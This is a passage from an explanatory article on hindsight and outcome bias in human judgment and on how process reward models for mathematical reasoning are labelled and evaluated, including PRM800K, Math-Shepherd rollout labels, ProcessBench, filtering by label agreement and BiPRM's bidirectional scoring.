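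The study's 90 participants each judged two scenarios, each with two possible outcomes, such as an experiment in which a chemical would either strengthen or weaken a hurricane. For one scenario, participants first saw the actual outcome and were told to answer as though they didn't know it. They gave that outcome an average probability of 58.85%. They then saw the same scenario without the outcome and were asked not to use any outcome information from the previous page, and the average was 49.22%. For the other scenario, participants gave their first judgment before learning the outcome, and the average was 49.83%. After they saw the outcome, the average rose to 62.79%.

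The same people who had failed to ignore the outcome on one page apparently succeeded on the next. Salmen and colleagues attribute this to what people infer from the questions. An experimenter who displays an outcome prominently seems to consider it relevant, even while asking people to ignore it. When the experimenter then removes the outcome and repeats the question, people infer that the experimenter wants a different answer.

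The averages alone aren't enough to tell whether participants reconstructed how the scenario had looked in foresight or gave up their opinion of it. The uninformed average was close to 50%, and a person who defaulted to even odds between the two possible endings would also answer 50%. Scenarios in which uninformed people strongly favour one ending would be a better test.

Knowing the outcome still affected judgments two weeks later, when 64 of the participants judged the scenarios again without the outcome on the page. Their average estimate was 54.22% for scenarios they had last judged without the outcome and 63.16% for those they had last judged with it. For scenarios that participants said were new to them, the average was 42.96%. Participants were also poor judges of their own bias. They could say whether each answer resembled hindsight or foresight, but what they said depended on which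 question had come first, while their estimates depended on whether the outcome was on the page.

People may thus be able to give a roughly unbiased estimate soon after learning a result, if the result is out of sight and the question clearly tells them to ignore it. In both studies, the instruction alone failed while the result remained in view. Lightman and colleagues' labellers also had the correct answer in view, beside the problem. Salmen and colleagues asked only about probabilities, so their experiment does not show whether the same procedure would remove outcome bias from ratings of decisions.

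### Doctors, jurors and judges

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested 112 practising anesthesiologists on 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

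Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. These shifts are large given that every patient was harmed and only the severity varied. The rating method may have contributed, because reviewers judged the care by their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice rather than by a list of requirements.

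Courts face the same difficulty in negligence suits. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, based an experiment on a common legal test that compares the cost of a precaution with the harm multiplied by its probability. In their scenario, a city had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch a drawbridge through the winter, when ice or debris caught under it could cause a flood. The operator cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the precaution was worth taking if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

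The 76 participants, all students, listened to a half-hour recording with slides. One group heard the evidence as presented at a planning hearing before any flood. The others heard nearly identical testimony at a trial after a flood had damaged a bakery, and were told to use only the information available when the city made its decision. In the hearing group, 24% (6 of 25) wanted to hire the operator, while 57% (29 of 51) of the trial group found the city at fault for not hiring the operator.

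Participants at the trial also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, which is consistent with hindsight bias. But the estimates don't fully explain the verdicts. Among people who reached the same verdict, estimates were similar before and after the flood. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged that some participants might have chosen a verdict first and then given an estimate above or below 10% to match. If so, the flood could have changed their verdicts directly, which would be closer to outcome bias. The change of setting also complicates the comparison, because a trial, unlike a planning hearing, encourages people to assign blame.

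Hindsight also biases professional judges. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a study in which judges who knew about the harm believed they would have foreseen it to a much greater extent than uninformed judges actually did. The informed judges were also more likely to find negligence. In that study, perceived foreseeability did account for the effect on the verdicts. *Hindsight Evidence* cites similar results for administrative law judges, who were more likely to say that a store had improperly detained an African American teenager if he turned out not to have stolen anything.

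### What reduces the bias

Simple warnings have mostly failed to prevent hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed earlier attempts and reported that the bias persisted despite appeals to try harder, rewards for unbiased answers and explanations of the bias. Salmen and colleagues told all their participants about the bias at the start, and it still appeared. The evidence on outcome bias is more mixed, since experiments on how people judge auditors suggest that awareness of the effect and fairly unobtrusive instructions can counteract it.

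Thinking about how events could have gone differently works better, but apparently only if people actually do it. Half of Kamin and Rachlinski's trial participants heard a judge warn them about hindsight and tell them to think of all the ways the event might have happened differently or not at all. The defence lawyer also asked them to imagine that no flood had occurred. Of this group, 56.0% found the city at fault, compared with 57.7% of those who heard no such advice. In the earlier studies that reduced the bias, participants had to give reasons why other outcomes might have occurred, or list facts that supported those outcomes. Kamin and Rachlinski therefore suggested verdict forms that require jurors to write out alternatives. Even the successful methods reduced hindsight bias without eliminating it.

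Paying attention to the decision-maker's reasons may also help. Aiyer and colleagues cite work in which outcome bias shrank when researchers emphasised the intentions behind a decision before asking people to evaluate it. Baron and Hershey similarly recommended that, when a decision turns out badly, people analyse it again from the point of view of the decision-maker at the time.

The most direct remedy for hindsight bias is to hide the outcome from the reviewer. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split negligence trials so that jurors judge the defendant's conduct before they learn what followed. They thought this might be the only way to remove the bias completely, but saw great practical difficulties, since jurors would still guess that someone had been hurt. If a hospital sends reviewers only its disasters, they can guess the outcome too, so the hospital would have to mix in cases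 that ended well. Scientific journals can hide results more easily. Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which peer reviewers recommended a forged manuscript more often when it reported positive results than when an otherwise identical version reported none. Some journals now offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers judge the question and methods before the results exist.

Organisations can also try to change whether people answer for how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they made it (process accountability). Outcome accountability gives people a reason to avoid good bets that might end badly. Kamin and Rachlinski argued that biased verdicts would likewise make potential defendants spend too much on safety. In their own example, this seems to depend on the penalty. If the chance of a flood is 7% a year, a city that had to pay for every flood would lose $70,000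 a year on average, less than the operator's $100,000 cost. But an official who would lose their job after a flood might hire the operator anyway.

Process accountability removes that incentive only if the people who review the process can judge it fairly. Baron and Hershey told their participants to evaluate the decision itself and "the quality of thinking that went into it", which is a process standard, but the outcome still influenced them. An organisation that says only process counts, but reviews the process after the result is known, should expect the same bias. Asking reviewers to explain their verdicts may not prevent it. Kamin and Rachlinski's participants explained their decisions in writing, and Aiyer and colleagues' participants briefly explained their ratings, yet the outcome influenced both groups. Neither experiment compared them with people who gave no explanation, so explaining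 may have reduced the bias without removing it.

### Legal rules against hindsight and the case for outcomes

Some legal standards forbid hindsight. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that courts must judge a police officer's use of force by whether it was reasonable given the circumstances the officer faced at the scene, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". A year earlier, in *Sherrod v. Berry*, a federal appeals court applied the same idea to evidence. An officer had shot a driver who reached into his coat, and a search found no weapon. The majority ruled that the jury should not learn that the driver was unarmed, because jurors would then know more than the officer did when he fired.

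*Hindsight Evidence*, which discusses both cases, argues that courts exclude such information too readily. Outcomes can be evidence about a decision, for the Bayesian reasons given in the previous section. The dissenting judges in *Sherrod* similarly said that the absence of a weapon could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. An unarmed man has less reason to make a quick movement that looks like reaching for a gun. Only the officer and a few witnesses saw the movement, and they disagreed about it, so the jury lacked information that the officer had. Baron and Hershey call this Actor Information, and it is rational to infer it from the outcome.

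An experiment can therefore demonstrate outcome bias only if the outcome reveals no such information. The experiment with anesthesiologists may not meet this condition. A written summary omits much of what happened in the operating room, and a reviewer might reasonably take a permanent injury as a sign that the care was worse than the summary suggests. A 31-point shift seems too large for this explanation alone, but the design doesn't rule it out. The physician version of the bypass case has a milder form of the same weakness, because readers may suspect that the physician knew more about the patient than the 8% average.

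Baron and Hershey's other designs close this gap. In the roulette gambles, they stated the odds and told participants that the decision-maker had no other relevant information. In a later medical experiment, they added that the physician had only advised on the operation, that hospital staff had carried it out and that no more relevant information could be discovered. Good outcomes still raised ratings of the decision by 2.90 points on the scale from −30 to 30 and predictions of the physician's future competence by 3.41 points on a scale from 0 to 100. These effects are small, but a perfectly rational judge would have shown none. The card experiment provides stronger evidence because the outcome moved people's opinions in the wrong direction.

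One remaining objection is that participants may not have believed what they were told. Baron and Hershey acknowledged this but replied that a judge who disbelieves the stated facts without good reason is still biased. That reply is convincing for a fair roulette wheel but less convincing for a physician, because people have good reason to think that real physicians know things about their patients that a written summary leaves out.

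### Judging a mathematical step

These experiments concern decisions under uncertainty, where even the best choice can end badly. Luck does not affect whether a mathematical step is valid, though it can affect whether an invalid step leads to the right answer. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest whole number above 10 whose square is divisible by 12. A solver writes that the number itself must be divisible by 12, and answers 12. The answer is right but the step is false, because 6 squared is 36, which is divisible by 12 although 6 is not. If the problem had asked for the smallest such number above 12, the same step would have given 24 instead of the correct 18.

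In this example, the case for using the outcome is different because the solver has no private information that could make the step valid. A correct answer therefore can't justify a more lenient verdict in the way that a missing weapon can justify a harsher one. A judge can settle whether the step is valid by trying the number 6, and the answer shouldn't change that verdict.

Bias is also easier to measure in mathematics. Nobody knows the correct rating for the decision to have a bypass operation, so researchers can only compare groups that learned different outcomes. They can count how often people accept a false mathematical step with and without seeing the answer. None of the experiments described here did this, and their effect sizes can't be applied to proofs or calculations.

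Some causes of the bias could still affect graders. Knowing the ending changed which facts Fischhoff's students considered relevant, and a grader who knows that 12 is correct may pay less attention to the sentence that leads to it. A grader may also find a step more obvious than it was. *Hindsight Evidence* cites a patent study in which mock jurors who knew the solution to a technical problem were more likely to call the invention obvious than jurors who were given only the problem. Similarly, a reader who can see where a proof is going may fill in a missing argument without noticing that the solver never gave one.

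Even in mathematics, however, a solver choosing what to try next can't be sure the choice will work. A solver with an hour left may have to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and the better choice can fail. Anyone who grades that choice by whether it led to the answer is in much the same position as the participants who rated the man with the $200 and the gamble. Hiding the result protects such a grader from outcome bias. A grader who only needs to know whether a step is valid can also guard against the bias by working through the step again.

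## Step labels made from final answers and labels made by reading

Although a PRM is given only the prefix, the labels it learns from may come from someone who knew the correct answer. Developers make these labels in two main ways: a person or a language model reads a solution and marks where it goes wrong, or a program labels the steps using rollouts. Researchers often call both kinds of label "step correctness", although the two methods can give the same step opposite labels.

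### People who marked the first error

Uesato and colleagues gave annotators a reference solution alongside each model-written one and asked them to find the first major mistake. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. After discarding unreliable annotators' work, the researchers had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

How well the annotators agreed depended on the solutions. On the training problems, where the model's most common answer was wrong, two annotators named the same first mistake 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. In the final evaluation, every solution had the right answer, and annotators judged whether the whole trace was correct. They agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues attribute the lower agreement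 to errors behind right answers being subtler than the clear-cut mistakes that usually produce wrong ones. Kappa also tends to fall when most solutions have no errors, because annotators who pass nearly everything often agree by chance. Still, the annotators often disagreed about which right answers rested on bad reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues also trained an outcome reward model, labelling every step in a solution by whether the final answer was correct. Its step scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with outcome labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer, and they warn that the result may hold only where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. When each reward model chose among 96 solutions per problem, the final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time for the model trained on outcome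 labels and 14.1% for the one trained on human step labels. Among the right answers, 4.4% and 3.5% respectively had a flawed step, a gap much smaller than the disagreement between annotators.

Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style problems. They showed labellers the correct final answer because it sometimes cleared up the labellers' own misunderstandings, but withheld the reference solution so that labellers would not favour one route to the answer.

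The labellers also had reason to expect a mistake. After a small first phase, the researchers mostly picked solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their best process reward model (PRM) so far. Only 13.2% of the solutions in this main phase reached the correct final answer. Labellers stopped at the first bad step.

A sample record that OpenAI published with the dataset shows the procedure. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, which is 40,000. The third step of the solution gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is actually 320,000. The labeller rated the first two steps neutral and the third bad, and the task ended there. The other 13 steps, which factor 20! correctly but use the wrong factorization of 200,000 to reach an answer of 320,000, received no labels.

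These labels record more than validity. Under the instructions, labellers could give the top rating to a reasonable attempt that turned out to be the wrong direction, as long as this wasn't immediately obvious, which is close to a test of soundness. Labellers also had to reject any statement they would need pencil and paper to check, even if it was true.

Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of their test problems by using a PRM trained on this data to choose among many candidate solutions. Their outcome reward model did worse, but it was trained on different solutions. For a fairer comparison, they trained small reward models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels worked better than whole-solution labels at every data size. Among whole-solution labels, those from the large PRM worked better than those from checking the final answer, probably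 because the check passes solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

### Labels from sampled endings

Human labels are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* replaced them with rollouts from a model called the completer. If K of the N rollouts from a step reach the correct answer, the step receives one of two labels:

soft label = K/N

hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

The researchers used N = 8 and a 7-billion-parameter completer to label about 440,000 solutions without human annotators. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly because these fit a standard language-model pipeline. They then used it to select one of 256 candidate solutions to each of 500 competition problems, repeating the test with candidates from three different models. The selected answers were correct 44.5%, 46.0% and 47.0% of the time, compared with 40.4%, 43.7% and 45.3% for an outcome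 reward model.

In the 16 × 25 trace, two of eight continuations recovered from the false step 16 × 5 = 90, so the step gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1. If a stronger completer repaired the error in six of eight attempts, the soft label would rise to 0.75 and the hard label would stay at 1. The soft label would then be a worse measure of validity, because the step would still be false.

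The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If a completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a valid step, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the step gets a hard label of 0. More rollouts would reduce this error but would also label more false steps as correct. If the completer recovers from a false step 25% of the time, that step gets a label of 1 with probability 90% under eight rollouts and 99% under sixteen.

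### Two tests of a reward model

One of the two main ways researchers test process reward models (PRMs) is Best-of-N. A model writes N solutions to each problem, the PRM scores them, and a program checks the final answer of the highest-scoring one. This test is easy to run because it needs only reference answers, but it doesn't show whether a solution with the right answer reached it through sound reasoning.

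ProcessBench tests the reading of steps directly by asking a PRM to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. A response counts as correct only if it matches the experts' label. The PRM's score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on clean ones, so it is low if either accuracy is low. For example, one PRM passed 95.0% of the clean solutions on the hardest set of problems but located the error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 7.7.

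In 2025, Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team used both tests to compare four PRMs trained on different labels. They trained one on the *Math-Shepherd* data and one on PRM800K. They trained the other two on the same 860,000 solutions, labelled by rollouts for one and by a language model judge for the other. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the whole solution but not the reference answer, and had to stop at the first error. The figures below are averages over seven collections of problems for Best-of-8 and four for ProcessBench.

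| Labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The lower three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Human labels gave the best ProcessBench score from the least data. Zhang and colleagues describe them as the worst on Best-of-8, but the *Math-Shepherd* data scored lower.

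The evidence for this reversal is weaker on Best-of-8, which barely separated the methods, than on ProcessBench. The gap between human labels and the Qwen rollouts is 16.4 points on ProcessBench but only 1.0 point on Best-of-8, and about two thirds of that point comes from Minerva Math, one of the seven collections. All four PRMs also did worse on Best-of-8 than a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which averaged 66.2%.

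The comparison between rollouts and the model judge is the most direct, since both labeled the same solutions. Rollout labels gave a higher F1 on grade-school problems, 74.0 against 60.9, but the judge's labels did better on Omni-MATH, the hardest collection, with 36.1 against 19.8. On Omni-MATH, the rollout-trained PRM located only 12.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on almost half of the error-free solutions. This would be expected if the completer often failed from valid steps, causing them to be mislabeled. The human labels are harder to compare because they cover different solutions, written by another model.

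### Why the two tests disagree

Suppose the candidates for 16 × 25 include the original trace, which ends with 400, and another that makes the same mistake but then correctly adds 320 and 90 to get 410. A PRM that has learned to find the first error will score both low at step 2, which gives little basis for choosing between them. A PRM that has learned to predict the final result will score the trace ending with 400 higher. The PRM that predicts results will therefore do better at best-of-N selection, while the one that finds errors will do better on ProcessBench.

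Zhang and colleagues checked how often PRMs catch the errors in flawed ProcessBench solutions that still reach the correct answer. In the 259 such solutions from Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data located 1.2% of the errors and the one trained on PRM800K located 28.2%. Best-of-N gives a PRM credit for accepting these solutions, so missing their errors can raise its score.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where in a solution each PRM gave its lowest score. A solution's overall score is usually the minimum or the product of its step scores, so it depends heavily on the lowest one. In four published PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They conclude that developers who optimise for Best-of-N push their PRMs towards judging the final answer instead of the process.

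But a PRM could show this pattern without such drift. If a model predicted the chance of success perfectly, its lowest score on any solution with a wrong answer would come at the end, when that chance reaches zero. Rollout labels train a PRM to predict that chance, so the pattern may come from the labels as much as from the choice of test.

How to combine step scores depends on how the steps were labeled. Multiplying the scores makes sense if each is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, but not if each is the chance of eventual success. A solution with an 80% chance of success after each of four steps still has an 80% chance, but the product of the four scores is 41%. Zhang and colleagues recommend using only the last score for rollout-trained PRMs, and found that this worked better in their main comparison. For two older rollout-trained PRMs, however, the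 last score did slightly worse than the product.

### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

To fix this, they labeled each solution with both rollouts and a model judge, and kept it only if the two agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions met this condition. A PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

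Agreement is informative because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. A completer may repair a false step without comment, while a judge may accept a false step because it looks plausible. However, if the judge catches the false step in the 16 × 25 trace but the hard label passes it, the filter removes the whole trace from the training data. The PRM must then learn to catch such errors from other solutions, mostly ones where the error prevented a correct final answer.

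It seems to do this fairly well. For their final models, Zhang and colleagues filtered 3 million samples down to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 67.6% on Best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench, and found 56.0% of the errors in the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers. A 72-billion-parameter version scored 69.3% on Best-of-8 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. An outcome reward model of the same size scored nearly as well on Best-of-8, at 68.9%, but only 38.9 on ProcessBench, so a good Best-of-8 score is poor evidence that a model can check steps.

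Zhang and colleagues also tested how many successful rollouts a step should need to count as correct. Results on both tests were best when even one success in eight was enough. Soft and hard labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. They argue that giving a correct step a soft label such as 0.4 makes it harder to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones.

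### When models repair their own mistakes

Language models now often correct their own errors partway through a solution, which helps them reach the right answer but also makes rollout labels too high for false steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard rollout labels with human labels from PRM800K and found that they matched on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the completer. Larger completers didn't help. Labels from a mathematical model with 1.5 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.698, compared with 0.549 for labels from a general model with 32 billion. The models also differ in their training, so size may not explain the gap, but the result casts doubt on the hope that stronger completers will make rollout labels accurate.

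To correct for this, they have a language model read every rollout that reaches the right answer and check whether a later step explicitly corrects the step under test. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. In the 16 × 25 example with six successes out of eight, suppose five continuations explicitly correct the 90 and one recalls that the product is 400 without mentioning the error. The soft label falls from 0.75 to 0.125, but the hard label is still 1 because that one rollout still counts as a success.

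Some labels therefore remain wrong, including low labels on valid steps from which the completer failed to reach the correct answer. To correct these, Xie and colleagues train a PRM and replace any label that differs from the PRM's score by more than a set threshold. They then retrain on the revised labels and repeat, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

All three of their PRMs were trained on the same 128,000 solutions. The results in the Best-of-8 column come from a different solver and different problems than those in the Qwen comparison.

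| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rollouts | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Rollouts with repairs removed | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| The same, after iterative relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9% |

One test solution treats 481 as prime, though it equals 13 × 37. The PRM trained on plain rollouts gave this step 88.9 out of 100. Removing the repairs lowered the score to 42.6, and relabelling lowered it to 35.8. Again, the gain was much larger on ProcessBench than on Best-of-8, where a majority vote scored 75.8%, almost the same as the best PRM.

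The relabelling works better than its justification suggests. Xie and colleagues assume that few labels are wrong once the repairs are gone, so when the PRM strongly disagrees with a label, the label is usually wrong. But in their check, with the completer and reader they used for training, about 31% of the corrected labels still disagreed with the human ones. A PRM that revises its own training data could also entrench errors it makes confidently. The ProcessBench results suggest that this harm did not outweigh the benefit here, though it might with a weaker starting model.

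### Scoring usefulness openly

Rollout labels look less faulty if the aim is to measure usefulness. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, make that the explicit goal. They define the gain of a prefix as the chance that a solver succeeds when given the prefix, minus its chance when starting from scratch:

gain of steps 1 to t = q_t − q_0

The gain adds up the usefulness of all the steps so far. A soft label is q_t alone, so it also reflects how easy the problem is. If a solver gets a problem right 90% of the time unaided, a first step that only restates the question would get a soft label of about 0.9 but a gain of 0. If the unaided rate is 10%, a step that raises the chance of a correct answer to 50% gets a lower soft label, 0.5, but a higher gain, 0.4.

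Zhou and colleagues cut solutions off at points from 10% to 90% of their length, so that the final answer was never visible. To estimate gains, they had each of six small "student" models complete every prefix eight times. They then adjusted for differences in scale between the students, averaged their gains, and compared prefixes of the same problem in pairs. They used the resulting 280,000 comparisons to train a Prefix Utility Model, which scores a prefix without seeing what follows.

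The students' average gains followed similar curves over the course of a solution, but their gains on individual prefixes agreed only moderately. A version of the model that gave more weight to weak students was better at choosing solutions for a weaker solver, and a version that gave more weight to strong students was better for a stronger solver.

In beam search, a program extends many partial solutions at once and keeps the ones a reward model scores highest. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated the steps for 500 competition problems, the search's accuracy with the standard PRM fell from 43.2% for 4 initial candidates to 23.0% for 100. A larger pool gave the search more chances to find partial solutions that the PRM overrated. With the Prefix Utility Model, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 73.6%.

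Zhou and colleagues present this as a contrast between correctness and usefulness, but the standard PRM in their tests learned from *Math-Shepherd* labels, which are rollout labels. The experiment therefore doesn't show that usefulness is a better guide than validity as judged by a careful reader. Subtracting q_0, each student's unaided success rate, can't explain much of the gain in accuracy either. Both prefixes in a training pair belong to the same problem, so q_0 cancels out and only the difference between the two values of q_t remains. The improvement over a model trained on the same prefixes to predict q_t more likely comes from the mix of students or the way the improved model learned from them.

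Another baseline in these tests was Conditional Reward Modeling, a 2025 method that uses conditional probability to link step scores to the final result. Each score depends on the steps before it, and the scores combine into a single chance of success, which avoids the faulty multiplication described above. In the Llama test with 100 candidates, it reached 65.6%, far above the standard PRM but below the Prefix Utility Model. BiRM, also from 2025, gives a partial solution two scores, one for the correctness of the steps so far and one for the chance of eventual success. The idea comes from A*, a route-finding algorithm that adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance left. BiRM's name refers to "bi-directional" rewards, but unlike some other reward models, BiRM does not read later steps. Both methods use hindsight only in their training labels and predict the result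 from the prefix, so they can score a step as soon as it appears.

### What each kind of label measures

| Label | What the labeller uses | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| First error marked by people | The steps and the correct answer, sometimes a reference solution | Mostly validity, with some usefulness and soundness |
| First error marked by a model | The full trace, without a reference answer | Validity, as far as the model can check it |
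| Hard rollout label | Sampled endings and the reference answer | Whether the completer can still succeed |
| Soft rollout label | The same | The completer's chance of success, q_t |
| Change in the soft label | The same | Usefulness to that completer |

Reading a step is a natural way to judge whether it is valid, but a poor way to measure its usefulness. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes a system that searches documents before it answers, with step labels from a language model. A stronger model that audited these labels agreed with them closely on answer steps (a kappa of 0.82), moderately on search steps (0.52), and barely more than chance on reasoning steps (0.12), where the labeller had to decide whether a passage added "new useful information". Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, so the last figure is rough. Rollouts would replace this vague question with a measurable one,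 at least for tasks whose final answers a program can check.

Formal proof checking can also give validity labels a firmer basis than reading does. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for ordinary mathematical prose. These labels do not require a final answer or a judge's opinion of the step, but their accuracy depends on how accurately the prose is translated into formal statements.

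No row in the table measures soundness directly. Suppose a solver sensibly tries to factor an equation that turns out to have no simple factors. A reader who checks only validity finds nothing wrong with the attempt, while its rollout label depends on how often the completer abandons factoring in time to reach the correct answer. PRM800K's instructions came closest to measuring soundness by allowing full marks for a reasonable attempt in the wrong direction, but the labellers already knew the answer when they judged what was reasonable.

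## Reward models tested with and without the later steps

The process reward models (PRMs) in the previous section learned from different labels, but each scored a step from its prefix alone. Li and colleagues note that this suits a search, because the later steps don't exist yet. Once a solution is complete, a judge can also read the later steps when scoring an earlier one.

Ordinary test scores can't show whether seeing the later steps helps, because the judges differ in too many other ways. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave general language models the whole solution and asked them to name the first wrong step. The best, OpenAI's o1-mini, had an average F1 (the test's combined accuracy on flawed and clean solutions) of 87.9, while the best process reward model (PRM) had 56.5. But the language models could also reason in writing before they answered, and Zheng and colleagues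 attribute the language models' lead to this.

A fair test would change only what the judge can see. BiPRM (2025) and GPRM (2026) come close to providing one. Zhang, Gao and colleagues presented BiPRM at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

### A second score, read from the end

BiPRM scores each step t of a finished solution as follows.

1. A PRM reads the problem and then steps 1 to t in order, and gives step t a forward score, F.
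2. The same PRM reads the problem and then the steps in reverse, from the last one back to t, and gives step t a backward score, B.
3. A small network takes the PRM's internal state at step t from both readings and produces a weight w between 0 and 1.

The final score is

w × F + (1 − w) × B

and the lowest step score becomes the score of the whole solution. The extra network adds 0.3% to the size of the model. The two readings can run side by side, so scoring takes only about 5% longer, although it needs nearly twice the computation.

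The backward score leaves out the steps before the one being scored. In the 16 × 25 trace from the first section, the backward reading of step 2 (16 × 5 = 90) includes the problem and step 3, but not step 1. BiPRM therefore never reads the steps before and after a given step together. It combines a score that uses only the earlier steps as context with one that uses only the later steps, and the small network sets the weight of each.

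Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained BiPRM and ordinary forward PRMs on the same *Math-Shepherd* data, starting from three base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They first tested both on Best-of-N, in which the PRM picks one of 8 to 128 candidate solutions. BiPRM did better in all 54 combinations of base model, training loss, solver and problem set. The average relative gain was 10.6%, or about 3.8 percentage points.

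They ran ProcessBench on the 1.5-billion-parameter model only. The F1 scores below are averages over three training losses.

| Problem set | Forward only | Both directions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 43.8 | 48.2 |
| MATH | 29.1 | 33.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 10.3 | 21.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 15.1 | 18.3 |
| All four | 24.6 | 30.2 |

The overall rise from 24.6 to 30.2 is a relative gain of 23%. The paper's headline figure of 37.7% is the average of 12 relative gains, one for each combination of problem set and loss function, so cases with low starting scores can raise it sharply. On OlympiadBench, one version rose from 13.3 to 32.9, a gain of 147%. Without the three OlympiadBench results, the average falls to 17.7%. In two of the 12 cases, the gain was 0.2 points or less.

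When an F1 score is very low, a small improvement in locating errors can also raise it by a large percentage. If a PRM that passes 90% of clean solutions goes from locating 4% of errors to locating 8%, its F1 almost doubles, from 7.7 to 14.7, though it still misses 92% of them. BiPRM's F1 of 30.2 is far below the 56.5 that a forward PRM reached after training on human labels. That PRM was larger, with 7 billion parameters, so the comparison is loose, but the gain from the second reading looks small next to the gain from better labels and a larger model.

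### More computation or more information

BiPRM reads every solution twice, so it might do better only because it uses more computation. To check this, Zhang, Gao and colleagues compared it with pairs of PRMs that read in the same direction, averaging each pair's scores. The table shows mean Best-of-N accuracy over the 12 settings they tested.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One forward PRM | 46.9% |
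| One backward PRM | 46.3% |
| Two forward PRMs | 47.7% |
| Two backward PRMs | 47.7% |
| Forward and backward, equal weights | 49.8% |
| BiPRM, learned weight | 50.9% |

BiPRM came first in all 12 settings, so the two directions contribute different information. Most of the improvement comes from using both directions, and the learned weight adds about one point.

More surprisingly, the backward PRM nearly matched the forward PRM even though it scored each step without seeing the earlier ones. It can hardly have been checking whether each step followed from them. But it saw the final answer from the start, and Best-of-N measures only whether the chosen solution has the right final answer. The backward reading may therefore serve largely as a second judgment of the answer.

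If so, the gain may not carry over to finding wrong steps. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven PRMs by Best-of-8 accuracy and again by how well they told right steps from wrong ones. The two rankings were unrelated, with a Somers' D (a measure of rank agreement from −1 to 1) of −0.05. With 13 PRMs and two more problem sets, the agreement was still only 0.28. Zhang, Gao and colleagues compared the equal-computation pairs only on Best-of-N, so we don't know how much of the ProcessBench gain comes from extra computation.

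### Early steps, late steps and the labels behind them

Zhang, Gao and colleagues also measured how far each score was from the label at different points in a solution. The backward PRM was more accurate over roughly the first third and the forward PRM near the end, while BiPRM was more accurate than either throughout. The learned weight was greater for the backward score early on and shifted towards the forward score later. This pattern would be expected if scores in each direction become more accurate as the model reads more text. Song and colleagues likewise found that PRMs were better at catching errors that came later in a solution.

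However, the labels in this analysis came from *Math-Shepherd*, which counts a step as correct if at least one sampled ending reaches the right answer. If a solution reached the right answer, its early steps could evidently lead there, so they probably have positive labels. A reader who recognises the right answer can therefore predict the early labels without examining the early steps. The backward reading's early advantage may show only that it is good at predicting rollout labels. ProcessBench is a fairer test because people marked its errors, but the PRMs tested on it had still learned from rollouts.

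The paper's main example is the false conjecture discussed in the first section, that the nth term of the sequence 1, 3, 7, 15 is 2n − 1. Zhang, Gao and colleagues say the forward PRM gave the conjecture a perfect score because it could not see the later steps. But the terms in step 1 already refute the conjecture, and step 2 includes the observation that adding 1 to each term produces powers of 2, which points to the correct formula, 2ⁿ − 1.

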